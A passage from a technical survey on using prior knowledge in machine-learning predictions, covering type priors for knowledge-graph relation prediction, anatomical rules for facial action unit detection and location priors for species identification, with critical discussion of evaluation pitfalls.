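| FB15K | QuatE | 82.2 | 80.8 | 91.6 |
| YAGO26K-906 | TransE | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.8 |
| YAGO26K-906 | RotatE | 92.8 | 93.3 | 92.8 |
| YAGO26K-906 | QuatE | 91.7 | 92.0 | 92.9 |
| DB111K-174 | TransE | 66.6 | 67.6 | 74.8 |
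| DB111K-174 | RotatE | 65.9 | 70.1 | 76.5 |
| DB111K-174 | QuatE | 58.6 | 60.5 | 76.6 |

On DB111K-174, which comes from DBpedia, the three models were eight points apart on their own and less than two points apart after the multiplication. Much of their performance after the multiplication probably came from the prior.

On YAGO26K-906, the prior did not improve RotatE's Hits@1 and improved its mean rank only from 1.10 to 1.08. RotatE already ranked the correct relation first or second almost every time, leaving little to correct. Including the types in training worked slightly better for RotatE in this case.

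On FB15K, the combination barely beat TKRL, a 2016 method that builds type hierarchies into the embeddings and had already reached 92.8. This result is good evidence that types help, but weak evidence that late fusion is the best way to use them. TaRP with RotatE clearly beat JOIE, a 2019 method that also learns from types, by 76.5 to 71.8 on DB111K-174 and 92.8 to 90.1 on YAGO26K-906. On FB15K-237, a version of FB15K with 237 relations, it scored 94.3, compared with 92.9 for HAKE, a 2020 embedding model.

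Cui and colleagues also report that the method is more data-efficient, so it needs fewer training triples.

### Where types can do harm

A prior built from one graph's types can be used on another graph. Cui and colleagues tested this and concluded that type information generalizes well across datasets.

A borrowed prior could be right about most relations but badly wrong about a few. A relation whose types don't match across the two graphs gets almost no prior probability and drops to the bottom of the list. If one test triple in a hundred fell 400 places and the others kept their ranks, Hits@1 would drop by one percentage point at most, but mean rank would worsen by 4. Someone who only wants the top answer might accept that, but a curator who reads down the list for missing facts would not find some of them. Tempering the prior or giving it a floor would limit these drops.

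On FB15K, adding type triples to training lowered RotatE from 80.2 to 73.6, while using the types as a prior in late fusion raised it to 92.9. One possible reason is that training spreads errors in the types. A wrong type shifts an entity's embedding, which changes the scores of all other triples that involve the entity. In late fusion, a wrong type for Helen Mirren affects only questions about her, though a mistake in a relation's types can affect questions about other entities.

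### Is the product really Bayes' rule?

TaRP's formula has the form of Bayes' rule, but exp(−distance) isn't a true likelihood. For each relation, P(h, t | r) should add up to one over all pairs of entities. The exponentials instead have a total that varies by relation. A relation that fits loosely with many pairs has a large total, and dividing by that total would lower its likelihood for every pair. TaRP leaves out this division, which gives such relations an unjustified advantage.

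The scale of the distances is also arbitrary, and it determines how much weight the prior has. Suppose the distance is 3 for one relation and 4 for another. The first is then e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely before the prior is applied, and a prior of 5:1 in favour of the second makes the second more probable. If training had doubled both distances, the gap would be 2, the ratio would be e² ≈ 7.4, and the first relation would remain more probable despite the prior. The embedding model ranks the relations identically in both cases. Any training setting that increases the scale of the distances therefore weakens the prior. A temperature fitted on held-out triples would fix the scale, as it did for the overconfident toad classifier.

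*MedRAGChecker* (2026) checks medical claims by applying the sigmoid function to minus the TransE distance, then averaging the result with a score from the text, using a tuned weight. The embedding score is at most 0.5, for a perfect fit, and falls to 0.12 at a distance of 2, so it can never indicate that a claim is more likely true than false. *BLADE* (Shihab, Tamanna and colleagues, 2026) removes this ceiling by subtracting the distance from a margin learned for each relation, then multiplying by a learned scale.

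Combining the prior with RotatE may also count type information twice. RotatE was trained on many place_of_birth triples that link people to places, so its distances already reflect the types to some extent, even without type labels. The overlap was far from complete, since a prior that only repeated what RotatE had learned couldn't have corrected so many errors on FB15K. But the posterior may still be too confident, and Hits@1 and mean rank wouldn't show it because they use only the order of the answers.

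Dividing by the total over all relations also assumes that exactly one relation is correct. If Helen Mirren was both born in Chiswick and lived there, the 0.88 and 0.12 in the table would be misleading as probabilities, but they could still be used to rank the relations.

Each relation's types could come from a schema written in advance or from the types that the relation joins in the data. If that data included test triples, the correct relation would always match the types of its test entities, which would inflate the results. In a test of data efficiency, a system trained on only some of the triples would indirectly use the rest if its type sets came from the full training set. In their poster summarizing the work, Cui and colleagues don't say which triples the type sets draw on, so either problem is possible. For their own method, Shihab and colleagues call outside knowledge a prior only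 if everything that defines it is fixed independently of the data under analysis.

### Knowledge Vault: learning how far to trust the prior

Google had combined a knowledge graph with neural and other evidence on a much larger scale some years earlier, without assuming a likelihood. In *Knowledge Vault*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2014) describe a system that collected facts from the web and checked them against priors learned from Freebase. They compare it to speech recognition, with the web extractions as the noisy audio and the graph as the language model.

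Freebase had no place of birth for 71% of the people in it and no nationality for 75%. Programs that extract facts from web pages can fill these gaps, but they make many mistakes. *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) reports that the accuracy of Google's 12 extractors ranged from 0.09 to 0.78. If an extractor confused Barack Obama with his father and returned Kenya as his birthplace, a prior based on other facts, such as his having been president of the United States, could flag the mistake.

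Knowledge Vault had two kinds of prior, and both drew on more than the entity types that TaRP uses. The first, the path ranking algorithm, looks for chains of relations that tend to connect the same pairs of entities as the relation being predicted. To predict where somebody went to college, it learned that athletes drafted from a school's team attended that school, and that people often attend the same college as their siblings. The sibling rule was right 55% of the time. The second prior was a small neural network that gave each entity and relation a list of 60 numbers, much as an embedding model does. The neural network is therefore part of the prior here, and the evidence comes from web pages.

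Dong and colleagues combined these signals by training a classifier for each relation. Its inputs were the scores from the priors and, for each extractor, the average confidence and the square root of the number of sources. They then calibrated the output with Platt scaling. Unlike multiplication, a trained classifier can learn how reliable each prior is for each relation and discount signals that overlap. The signals did overlap here, because the text extractors had also learned from Freebase. However, the classifier needs labelled triples from both sources together, so replacing a prior with a better one requires at least checking that the learned weights still suit it.

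For example, the extractors gave a probability of 0.14 that Barry Richter, an ice hockey player, had studied at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, based on two indirect sentences. Freebase recorded that he was born and raised in Madison, and the fused probability was 0.61. The odds rose from about 0.16 to 1.56, as if the graph had supplied a likelihood ratio of nearly 10.

Across 1.6 billion candidate triples, adding the priors raised the number of triples with a probability above 0.9 from about 100 million to 271 million. About a third of these weren't yet in Freebase. The number of uncertain triples (those with probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7) fell, partly because the system now rejected many of them.

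These totals depend on how Dong and colleagues labelled triples. They labelled a triple true if Freebase contained it, and false if Freebase had some other value for the same subject and relation. They left out triples for which Freebase had no value. If Freebase lists only five of a film's actors, a correct triple naming a sixth counts as false. The priors were also learned from Freebase, so they are likely to share its gaps.

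To test the labels, human raters checked 1,000 triples and reached a verdict on 695. The measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true triple scores higher than a randomly chosen false one:

| Labels | Priors alone | Extractors alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived from Freebase | 0.943 | 0.872 | 0.959 |
| Human raters | 0.843 | 0.852 | 0.869 |

The priors raised the extractors' score by 0.087 when measured against Freebase's labels, but by only 0.017 when measured against human judgment. Dong and colleagues take the modest drop in the combined score under human judgment as indirect support for their labelling rule, but the priors' own score dropped the most. The priors still helped, though by much less than the jump to 271 million suggests. The same caution applies to any test of a prior against the graph it came from.

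Knowledge Vault also reports that forcing the probabilities of all candidate birthplaces to add up to one worked poorly in early experiments, because more than one answer can be correct, such as Honolulu and Hawaii.

### Graphs without complete types, and newer models

TaRP requires recorded types. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Triplet Plausibility*, argue that this requirement is becoming unrealistic because graphs built by large-scale extraction outgrow any schema written beforehand. They train a network to use an entity's existing relations to predict which others suit it. *Type-Less yet Type-Aware Inductive Link Prediction with Pretrained Language Models* (2025) instead uses a language model to produce an implicit type for each entity and includes it in the graph model's features.

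*AutoOntic* (2026) extracts the types from text along with the facts. For each relation, it counts how often each pair of types occurs and divides by the relation's total. This gives the probability of the types given the relation, so it can't be used directly as TaRP's prior, which is the probability of the relation given the types. Converting one to the other with Bayes' rule requires the relation's overall frequency. Suppose 90 of a rare relation's 100 triples join a person to a film, while 2,000 of a common relation's 10,000 do. The rare relation scores 0.9 and the common one 0.2, but the common relation is about 22 times as frequent among triples that join a person to a film.

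Most recent work on graphs and language models adds the knowledge before the final prediction. *Ontology-Enhanced Knowledge Graph Completion using Large Language Models* (2025), for example, writes the permitted types into the language model's prompt. *Overcoming the Impedance Mismatch* (Dhayalkar, 2026) sorts the ways of joining graphs and language models into prompts, embeddings and attention, and has no category for combining finished predictions. Something close to late fusion is still used in reranking. *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes KGR³, a system that pools candidates from an embedding model and a language model and then reorders them.

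*RAHC* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both hard and soft rules to fill in missing conditions in records of chemical experiments, such as the solvent or the temperature. The hard rules check properties such as the answer's type and the chemical elements involved, and remove candidates that are definitely invalid. If there is too little knowledge to decide, the candidate stays. The soft rules come from past experiments and the literature, and affect only the ranking. A learned gate combines them with the network's own features and sets their weight separately for each candidate. By contrast, TaRP gives its prior the same weight everywhere, and Knowledge Vault learns one set of weights per relation.

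Sun and colleagues compute all rule statistics from training records only, which rules out the leak that remains possible in TaRP. They measure success by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of one divided by the correct answer's rank. For porous materials called metal-organic frameworks, their best versions improved MRR over MAYPL, a graph model without rules, by 14.8% for solvents, 15.6% for temperatures and 6.4% for reaction times. But MRR barely distinguishes a moderate drop in rank from the very large drop that a mismatched prior could cause. A drop from 2nd to 400th place lowers a question's reciprocal rank by about 0.50, only slightly more than the 0.45 for a drop from 2nd to 20th.

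BLADE, a system from Shihab and colleagues, takes its outside knowledge from a language model. Llama 3 70B rated the plausibility of 20,000 to 60,000 triples per graph. A small "teacher" network learned to imitate the ratings, and the graph model's training then rewarded agreement with the teacher. On FB15K-237, this lowered the calibration error from 0.049 to 0.018. The MRR of 0.365 was about the same as the 0.368 of SimKGC, a model that reads entity descriptions, so the main benefit was better-calibrated probabilities. That benefit disappeared when Shihab and colleagues shuffled the teacher's scores among triples of the same relation. It therefore depended on ratings of particular facts, not just on which relations are generally plausible.

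BLADE can also use the teacher again after training, to find true facts missing from a graph. It multiplies the model's probability by a correction for facts the graph omits, a confidence factor and the teacher's rating. In a test on known facts that had been hidden, the full product reached an average precision-recall score of 0.863, compared with 0.805 without the confidence factor and the teacher's rating. The full product counts the teacher's ratings twice, because they have already shaped the model's probability. That may be harmless for ranking facts to check, and Shihab and colleagues don't present the result as a true posterior. They also warn that Llama's training data may have included the benchmark's facts, which their tests couldn't rule out.

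How much a second source can add depends on whether its knowledge is new. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Oracle, will I ever learn?*, measured this with an oracle, a hypothetical selector that picks the best-ranked prediction from a group of models for each question about a missing entity. The models include ten neural models and two rule miners, which extract explicit rules from the graph. With two copies of each neural model, the oracle's MRR was 0.67, 0.58 and 0.66 on three benchmarks. Adding two copies of each rule miner left all three figures unchanged. But the rule miners had learned from the same training triples as the neural models, whereas TaRP's types and Knowledge Vault's web pages brought in information from elsewhere.

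Late fusion can beat the oracle, because an answer that two sources both rank second can come first in their product. But on each benchmark, all the models got the same third or so of the questions wrong, even with the best of up to 20 training runs to choose from. Méroué and colleagues suggest that some of these questions may be unanswerable from the training triples, in which case only knowledge from outside the graph would help.

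## Priors built from rules alone: recognising facial movements

Range maps, language models and knowledge graphs are all built from records, and a prior learned from records inherits their quirks. A prior for facial movements can be derived from anatomy with almost no records. If we know which muscles move which parts of the face, we can work out which movements tend to occur together without counting them in photographs.

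Psychologists describe facial expressions with the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It breaks expressions into action units, small visible movements such as raising the inner brow or pulling up the lip corners. A detector classifies each unit as present or absent in an image. Several units can be present at once, so eight units allow 256 combinations, many of which hardly ever occur.

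Facial muscles constrain each other, so one movement can make another more or less likely. The middle of one muscle group in the scalp and forehead lifts the inner brow, and its sides lift the outer brow. According to the FACS manual, most people find it difficult to raise the outer brow deliberately without also raising the inner brow, so seeing one movement makes the other more likely. Other movements oppose each other. One muscle pulls the lip corners up in a smile and another pulls them down, so seeing the lip corner puller makes the lip corner depressor less likely.

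### From anatomical rules to a prior

Li, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Data-Free Prior Model for Facial Action Unit Recognition*, turned such rules into a full prior over eight units. They wrote each rule as an inequality between probabilities:

| Kind of rule | Example | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Raising the outer brow makes a raised inner brow more likely | P(inner, given outer) > P(inner, given no outer) |
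| Rarity | Most of the time the outer brow isn't raised | P(outer) < P(no outer) |
| Combination | People rarely raise the outer brow and lower the brow while leaving the inner brow alone | P(this combination) < P(any other combination of the three units) |
| Time | A unit usually stays as it is from one video frame to the next | P(same state) > P(changed state) |

None of these rules contains a number, and Bayes' rule needs numbers. Li and colleagues got them by sampling:

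1. Draw a random value for every probability in the model, favouring draws far from earlier ones so that the samples cover the whole range.
2. Discard the set if it breaks an influence or rarity rule, and continue until about 1,000 sets have passed.
3. Use each set to generate 500 imaginary faces, each a list of units that are present or absent. These are the pseudo-data.
4. If a face has one of the rare combinations, keep it only one time in ten.
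5. Generate a next frame for each face, and reject pairs of frames that break the rules about time.
6. Learn the prior from the pseudo-data by counting, as if they were real labelled faces.

The influence rule allows the two inner brow probabilities to be 0.9 and 0.1, but also 0.51 and 0.50. If pairs are drawn uniformly and no other rule applies, those that satisfy this one average 2/3 and 1/3. Under the same assumptions, the rarity rule gives the outer brow an average probability of 1/4. Anatomy therefore determines only which probability is larger. The strength of the link comes from the sampling method, as does the one-in-ten rate for rare combinations, which Li and colleagues chose themselves.

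They fit a dynamic Bayesian network to the pseudo-data. This is a belief network like the one in the ovarian tumour work, but with extra links from each video frame to the next. For example, one link makes a cheek raiser more likely just after a lip corner puller, because smiles often develop in that order.

The last step joins this prior with the images. An image classifier produces a measurement for each unit, and the posterior is

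P(all units | all measurements) ∝ product over the units of P(measurement | unit) × P(unit | units that influence it)

Suppose the image contains no useful evidence about the inner brow, but the measurement for the outer brow is nine times as probable if the outer brow is raised. With the simplified numbers, the odds that the outer brow is raised go from 1:3 to 3:1, a probability of 0.75. The probability that the inner brow is raised then goes from 0.42 to 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1/3 ≈ 0.58, because it is linked to the outer brow.

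The first factor in the product is a likelihood, unlike TaRP's exponential of a distance. Li and colleagues used labelled images to estimate how probable each measurement is when its unit is present and when it is absent, so there is no training prior to divide out. But the product assumes each measurement depends only on its own unit. Both brow movements wrinkle the forehead, so one wrinkle could affect both measurements and be counted twice.

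"Data-free" describes only the prior, since the image classifier still learns from labelled faces. The prior also relies indirectly on data, because Li and colleagues drew some rules from earlier studies of recorded expressions and based its structure partly on a model that other researchers had learned from a database.

### Rules compared with data

Li and colleagues measured success by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of frames flagged by the detector that show the movement, and recall is the share of frames showing the movement that are flagged.

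F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 frames show a raised outer brow, and a detector flags 80 frames, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67. Its accuracy is 94%, but a detector that never flags anything would have 90% accuracy and an F1 of zero. F1 is therefore more informative than accuracy for rare movements.

F1 also depends on the database, so comparisons are safest within one database. A detector that flags every frame has an F1 of 0.67 if half the frames show the movement and 0.18 if a tenth do. *Impact of Action Unit Occurrence Patterns on Detection* (Hinduja, Canavan and Aathreya, 2020) found that the patterns in which action units occur strongly affect F1 on two standard databases.

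Li and colleagues tested the prior on two. Cohn-Kanade contains more than 100 people who pose simple movements while facing the camera. FERA contains professional actors who perform whole expressions and move their heads naturally. The test frames always came from people who weren't in the training frames. The figures are average F1, in percent:

| Test database | Images alone | With the rule-based prior | With a prior learned from the same database | With a prior learned from both databases |
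|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohn-Kanade | 69.8 | 78.1 | 79.6 | 77.8 |
| FERA | 46.0 | 50.9 | 52.6 | 50.6 |

The prior built from rules alone achieved about 85% of the data-trained prior's gain on Cohn-Kanade and about 74% on FERA, and building it required no labelled faces. Li and colleagues calculated that a data-trained prior needs at least 2,120 labelled frames. The real number is probably higher, because their formula assumes that frames are independent, while neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. FACS experts have to label these frames by hand, which is slow and expensive.

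The prior helped most with units that were hard to see but closely linked to others. On Cohn-Kanade, F1 rose from 51.0 to 67.0 for the inner brow raiser and from 43.6 to 56.8 for the outer brow raiser. The image classifier did badly on these units because it relied on skin texture, and raising the brows changes the shape of the face more than its texture. Earlier systems that tracked shape detected both brow movements much better than Li and colleagues' system did, even with its prior. Better image features would therefore have produced some of the same gain without the prior.

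### Moving a prior to another database

Next, Li and colleagues kept the image classifier trained on the test database but learned the prior from the other database. On Cohn-Kanade, the rule-based prior beat the prior learned from FERA for all eight units. F1 for the lid tightener was 86.5 with the rules and 75.5 with the FERA prior. For the lip corner depressor, it was 82.7 with the rules and 71.9 with the FERA prior, barely above the 70.1 from images alone. The rules also did better than a prior learned from Cohn-Kanade when the test database was FERA.

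The cause is dataset bias. How often two units appear together in a database depends on anatomy, but also on what the researchers asked people to do. Counting can't separate these influences, so a data-trained prior learns both. This helps on new faces from the same database, where people followed the same instructions, but hurts on other databases. The rule-based prior is less precise, but it mostly reflects anatomy, which carries over between databases. For example, its probabilities for the lid tightener lay between those learned from Cohn-Kanade and those learned from FERA.

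Pooling the two databases didn't solve the problem. The pooled prior did worse on each database than that database's own prior, and about 0.3 points worse than the rules. A gap of 0.3 is too small to show that the rules are better, but the pooled prior needed thousands of labelled frames to reach that score. With only two databases, pooling averages two biases and can't be expected to cancel them. A prior learned from twenty varied databases might well beat the rules.

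In a harder test, Li and colleagues also transferred the image classifiers between databases, training them on one and testing them on the other. All of them did poorly. The rule-based prior improved their F1 significantly, but the results on FERA were still below the 46.0 scored by a classifier trained on FERA and used without a prior. Knowing how the muscles interact can only partly make up for image features that don't transfer.

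### Faces that break the rules

Li and colleagues warn that their prior, like any prior, "may introduce bias" on samples that don't follow it. Their example is a controlled smile, in which someone tries to hide amusement or embarrassment. The lip corner puller then often occurs with the lip corner depressor and the chin raiser. The prior treats this combination as rare, so the system may miss it.

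An average F1 can hide this kind of harm because unusual faces are rare, though they may matter most to a psychologist who studies embarrassment. The rule can also become stricter as later papers reuse it. Cui, Song and colleagues (2020) write in *Knowledge Augmented Deep Neural Networks* that the lip corner puller and depressor "cannot show up together", but the inequalities they derive only make the combination less likely.

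### Combining an anatomical face model with a network

Sampling isn't the only way to use anatomy. In *Blendshape-augmented Facial Action Units Detection*, Cui and Ji (2020) start from a 3D model of a face. The model has a neutral shape and a set of displacements, one per action unit, that describe how points on the skin move when the unit is fully active. An expression is the neutral face plus a weighted sum of these displacements:

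face = neutral face + a₁ × displacement₁ + a₂ × displacement₂ + …

The program estimates the 3D positions of the points from a photograph, removes the effect of head movement, and finds the non-negative weights that best reproduce the face. A large weight means its unit is active.

Cui and Ji call this prediction top-down, but it depends on the photograph, so it is closer to a second piece of evidence from the same image, extracted by a knowledge-based method, than to a prior in the sense of Bayes' rule. Multiplying the two predictions would be risky because they can share errors, for example if a hand covers part of the face. Cui and Ji instead trained a small three-layer network to combine the face model's weight and an image network's probability into a final probability for each unit.

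They tested it on 732 frames from BP4D, a database of spontaneous expressions from 41 people. Average F1 over twelve units was 61.6 for the face model, 63.6 for the image network and 64.9 for the combination. The combination beat the image network on every unit, but not always the face model:

| Unit | Face model | Image network | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner brow raiser | 47.6 | 46.5 | 48.6 |
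| Outer brow raiser | 48.7 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Brow lowerer | 55.6 | 48.3 | 48.7 |
| Lip corner depressor | 37.5 | 49.8 | 51.8 |
| Average of all twelve | 61.6 | 63.6 | 64.9 |

For the outer brow raiser, the combination lost nearly all of the face model's 15-point advantage. Using only the better source for each unit would have given an average of 65.6. That choice relies on hindsight because it uses the test scores, but it shows how far the trained combiner fell short.

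In principle, a learned combiner can learn which source to trust, as Knowledge Vault's did for each relation, but only from the examples it is trained on. Cui and Ji describe training both the image network and the combiner on the training images. A network usually does much better on images it has already learned from, so the image network may have been more reliable during the combiner's training than it was on new faces. The face model's displacements came from anatomy, so they had no such advantage. Training the combiner on images that the network hadn't seen would have avoided the problem. The small number of frames may also have contributed, because three-fold testing left only about 490 for training, and few of those would have shown raised outer brows if that movement is as uncommon as Li and colleagues' rarity rule assumes.

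### Do the rules still help strong networks?

All these classifiers are weak by current standards. Li and colleagues used AdaBoost, an older method that isn't a neural network, on about 200 hand-designed texture features per unit. Cui and Ji's image network had three layers. A stronger classifier makes fewer errors for a prior to correct, and it may already have learned the links between units from its training data.

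An intermediate step was to use the rules during training instead of at the end. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Classifier Learning With Prior Probabilities for Facial Action Unit Recognition*, trained classifiers without any action unit labels, using probabilities from anatomy and emotion studies as constraints. Cui, Song and colleagues built a Bayesian network from similar rules and used it to supply the missing labels for a small image network. Their method also required a label for the overall expression in each training image, such as happiness, which is easier to label than action units.

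On 803 frames from BP4D, this gave an average F1 of 0.56 with no action unit labels, compared with 0.62 for training on all the labels without the rules. Adding the rules to 60% of the labels was enough to match 0.62, and adding them to all the labels gave 0.65. Results varied widely between action units. With no labels, the rules scored 0.44 on the outer brow raiser, compared with 0.36 for training on all the labels without the rules, but 0.55 on the lip corner puller, compared with 0.83.

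Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Learning of Facial Action Units and Expressions via Structured Semantic Mapping*, tested FACS rules on a much stronger network. It builds on CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions. Their rules are a table of which units belong to which expression, for example the cheek raiser and lip corner puller for happiness. The table feeds a mapping between the network's internal descriptions of units and expressions, so this is feature-level integration. The figures are average F1 on BP4D and DISFA, another database of spontaneous expressions:

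| System | BP4D | DISFA |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 66.2 | 69.6 |
| Network with fixed rules | 66.1 | 69.7 |
| Network also trained on expression videos and text descriptions | 67.7 | 70.6 |
| The same, with a mapping fixed to the rules | 67.3 | 70.2 |
| The same, with a mapping trained from random values | 67.2 | 70.2 |
| The same, with a mapping trained from the rules | 68.5 | 71.3 |

Adding fixed rules to the network alone gave no improvement, and it slightly lowered F1 once the network had learned from expression videos. The rules helped only as a starting point that training could change, which scored 1.3 and 1.1 points higher than a random start. Li, Zhang and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance. The text descriptions also come from FACS, so some of the knowledge was already in the system before the mapping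 was added.

On one part of DISFA, the full system also improved results for faces that don't fit the rules, though by less on average than for faces that do. Its gain over joint training alone was 5.1 points for faces whose units exactly matched a textbook expression, 1.5 points for partial matches and 3.7 points for poor matches. The full system also introduced errors on some individual faces. In seven of eight selected cases of this kind, switching off the mapping corrected the error.

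Anatomical rules seem to retain more value when the evidence is faint and examples are few. Micro-expressions are brief, involuntary movements that barely show, and the standard collections contain only a few hundred clips. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AULLM++*, detect action units in them with a system built around a language model. A graph links units that FACS describes as working together or against each other, and a learned weight balances those fixed links against links inferred from each clip. Their ablation, in percent F1, separates the value of having links from the value of having the anatomically correct ones:

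| Links between units | CASME II | SAMM | 4DME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 60.5 | 54.0 |
| Every unit linked to every other | 81.6 | 61.8 | 56.0 |
| Links from FACS | 82.4 | 62.6 | 57.7 |

Letting the units share information added 1.3 to 2.0 points, and restricting the links to those in FACS added another 0.8 to 1.7. These gains are much smaller than the eight-point gain on Cohn-Kanade in 2013, but the systems and databases differ too much for a direct comparison.

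Both 2026 systems add the rules before the final prediction. *Multi-modal Facial Action Unit Detection with Large Pre-trained Models* (2023) is closer to late fusion because it averages the final probabilities of strongly correlated units, such as the cheek raiser and lip corner puller. But it takes the correlations from the competition's training labels, so they can have the same bias as Li and colleagues' data-trained priors.

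Strong networks can learn such biases without any explicit prior. *Facial Action Unit Detection by Adaptively Constraining Self-Attention and Causally Deconfounding Sample* (2024) describes a network that wrongly reported a lid tightener together with an upper lip raiser because it had learned to link the two from its training samples. *AU-TTT* (2025) warns that high scores within one database can hide this kind of overfitting. Anatomical rules might therefore help modern networks most on unfamiliar databases, where they also helped most in 2013.

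The newer cross-database results are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of the rules. When Li, Zhang and colleagues trained on BP4D and tested on DISFA, F1 on five shared units was 46.5 for the network alone, 59.4 after joint training with expression videos and 67.1 for the full system. The last step added the text descriptions and the trained mapping together. Liu and colleagues report an average of 51.9 across six transfers between databases, compared with 47.3 for their previous system. The previous system had no links between units, but the new one also changed the image features and the training method.

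## Priors from location and from object relations in image recognition

A strong face network can learn much of the information in the anatomical rules from its training images. But a photograph's pixels contain only hints of where it was taken, so a species range map gives an image classifier information that it mostly lacks. These maps can be built from the millions of sightings that volunteers have recorded.

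### Learning where a species lives from sightings alone

Someone who photographs a spiny toad records that the species lives there, but not which of the thousands of other species don't, because confirming an absence takes a careful survey. *Generating Binary Species Range Maps* (Dorm, Lange and colleagues) points out that a model trained only on sightings could learn to predict every species everywhere.

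Mac Aodha and colleagues get their counterexamples by assuming that a species is absent wherever nobody has reported it. Their network turns a longitude, a latitude and a date into 256 numbers, and each species has 256 numbers of its own. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1. For each sighting, training makes three changes:

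1. It raises the score of the reported species at that place and date.
2. It lowers the scores of all other species at the same place and date.
3. It lowers scores at a random place and date, because most species are absent from most of the world.

The first change is weighted by the number of species, since thousands of lowered scores would otherwise outweigh the single raised one. The second is often wrong. At a pond where both toads live, for example, every sighting of a spiny toad lowers the European toad's score. Mac Aodha and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is very strong, but it lets the prior strongly penalize implausible answers.

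They also model the photographers. If someone who often posts photographs of toads visits a pond and posts none, that is weak evidence that toads are absent, but a birdwatcher posting none means little. The idea is sensible, but including photographers barely changed accuracy, raising it by 0.2 points on one set of photographs and lowering it by 0.2 on another. Including the date raised accuracy by about 0.3 points on both.

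The finished map multiplies the classifier's output, as it did for the toads, again assuming that image and place are independent once the species is known and that all species are equally common. The table shows the percentage of photographs for which the top answer was correct:

| Photographs | Image alone | With the location prior |
|---|---|---|
| iNat2018, 8,142 species, validation set | 60.2 | 72.7 |
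| iNat2018, public test set | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| iNat2017, 5,089 species, validation set | 63.3 | 69.6 |
| BirdSnap, 500 birds, simulated locations | 70.1 | 79.6 |
| NABirds, 555 birds, simulated locations | 76.1 | 81.5 |
| BirdSnap, the photographs' own locations | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| YFCC, 100 everyday categories | 50.2 | 50.7 |

The simulated locations overstate the benefit of the location prior. Mac Aodha and colleagues paired each bird photograph with the place and date of another sighting of the same species, so image and place are independent given the species. With BirdSnap's own locations, the gain from the prior fell from 9.5 points to 1.8. About 40% of those photographs had no location, so the prior couldn't affect them, but that accounts for only part of the drop. The iNat photographs are better evidence because they have real locations, and the prior still added between 6 and 12.5 points.

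Most of the gain from the prior remained when the classifier improved. Training on larger images raised iNat2018 validation accuracy to 66.2% without the prior and 77.5% with it.

Cruder priors gave lower accuracy on the same photographs. Counting sightings in a grid gave 67.3%, and counting the nearest sightings gave 68.7%. Feeding the location into the classifier, a form of feature-level integration, gave 65.6%, although Mac Aodha and colleagues retrained only the last layers for that comparison.

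Some location priors have made classifiers worse. The 2019 paper *Geo-Aware Networks for Fine-Grained Recognition* tested priors based on the sightings around each photograph, using four radii. The image classifier was right 70.1% of the time on its own and between 66.5% and 69.4% of the time with these priors. Neighbourhoods with no sightings are one likely cause. Mac Aodha and colleagues found that counts of nearby sightings worked better after they mixed in a uniform prior, which keeps a species from being ruled out because nobody has reported it in the area.

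How a model represents location also affects whether the prior helps. In *TorchSpatial* (2024), a benchmark of location models, the "tile" prior lowered mean reciprocal rank on iNat2018 from 0.705 to 0.673, while the "wrap" prior raised it to 0.807.

### The range model in iNaturalist's app

iNaturalist, a website and app where volunteers post photographs of wildlife and identify each other's finds, uses a location prior in its everyday service. Its image classifier suggests names for a new photograph, and a range model then reweights the suggestions. In September 2023, iNaturalist published the share of photographs for which the top suggestion was right:

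| Source of the suggestion | Top suggestion correct |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 75% |
| Image weighted by a grid of past sightings | 83% |
| Image weighted by the learned range model | 87% |

The grid had cells one degree wide and weighted each species by its share of the sightings in the surrounding cells. The range model learns from iNaturalist's observations and an elevation map, and covers about 80,000 species. It takes up less than 2% of the space the grid needed, so it could eventually run offline on a phone. It removed nearly half of the image classifier's errors and beat the grid in every region and group of species that iNaturalist checked. In May 2026, iNaturalist was still updating both models, adding more than 1,300 taxa that month.

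The app also uses the map as a filter, and by default shows only species that the model predicts are nearby. This filter keeps the correct species 94% of the time. In the remaining cases, the default list omits it, however clear the photograph is. Weighting by location is less strict, because a species that is unlikely nearby can still rank first if it closely matches the photograph.

An identification that conflicts with the map is usually wrong. iNaturalist ranked 2.1 million dragonfly observations by how unusual their locations were and sent the top 223 to an expert, who found that 197 of them (88%) were misidentified. For hoverflies, 267 of the 365 most unusual observations were wrong. But the remaining dragonflies included real discoveries, such as a species spreading into Colorado, and a location prior lowers the probability of the correct species in such cases.

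The accuracy figures are also unreliable because the test labels may themselves depend on location. One user commented on iNaturalist's announcement that California's three *Pseudacris* tree frogs can't be reliably told apart by appearance, yet nearly all identifications match a published range map. If people use a map to name a frog, a location prior's agreement with that map is counted as accuracy. Knowledge Vault had the same problem when Freebase supplied both its priors and its test labels. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the 12-point gain comes from this, but the effect should be largest for species that look alike, where a prior is also most useful.

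### Why the best range map isn't always the best prior

A range map shows whether a species lives at a place, but a prior should give the probability that an organism photographed there belongs to that species. If spiny toads and another toad species both live at a pond, an accurate range map gives each species a 1. If nine in ten toads photographed there are spiny toads, the prior should favor them 9:1.

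The weighting in Mac Aodha and colleagues' training blurs this difference. Let q be a species' share of all sightings at a place, and λ the weight on raising its score. Leaving aside the random places and the limits on how often common species appear in training, the score s that fits best satisfies

s / (1 − s) = λ × q / (1 − q)

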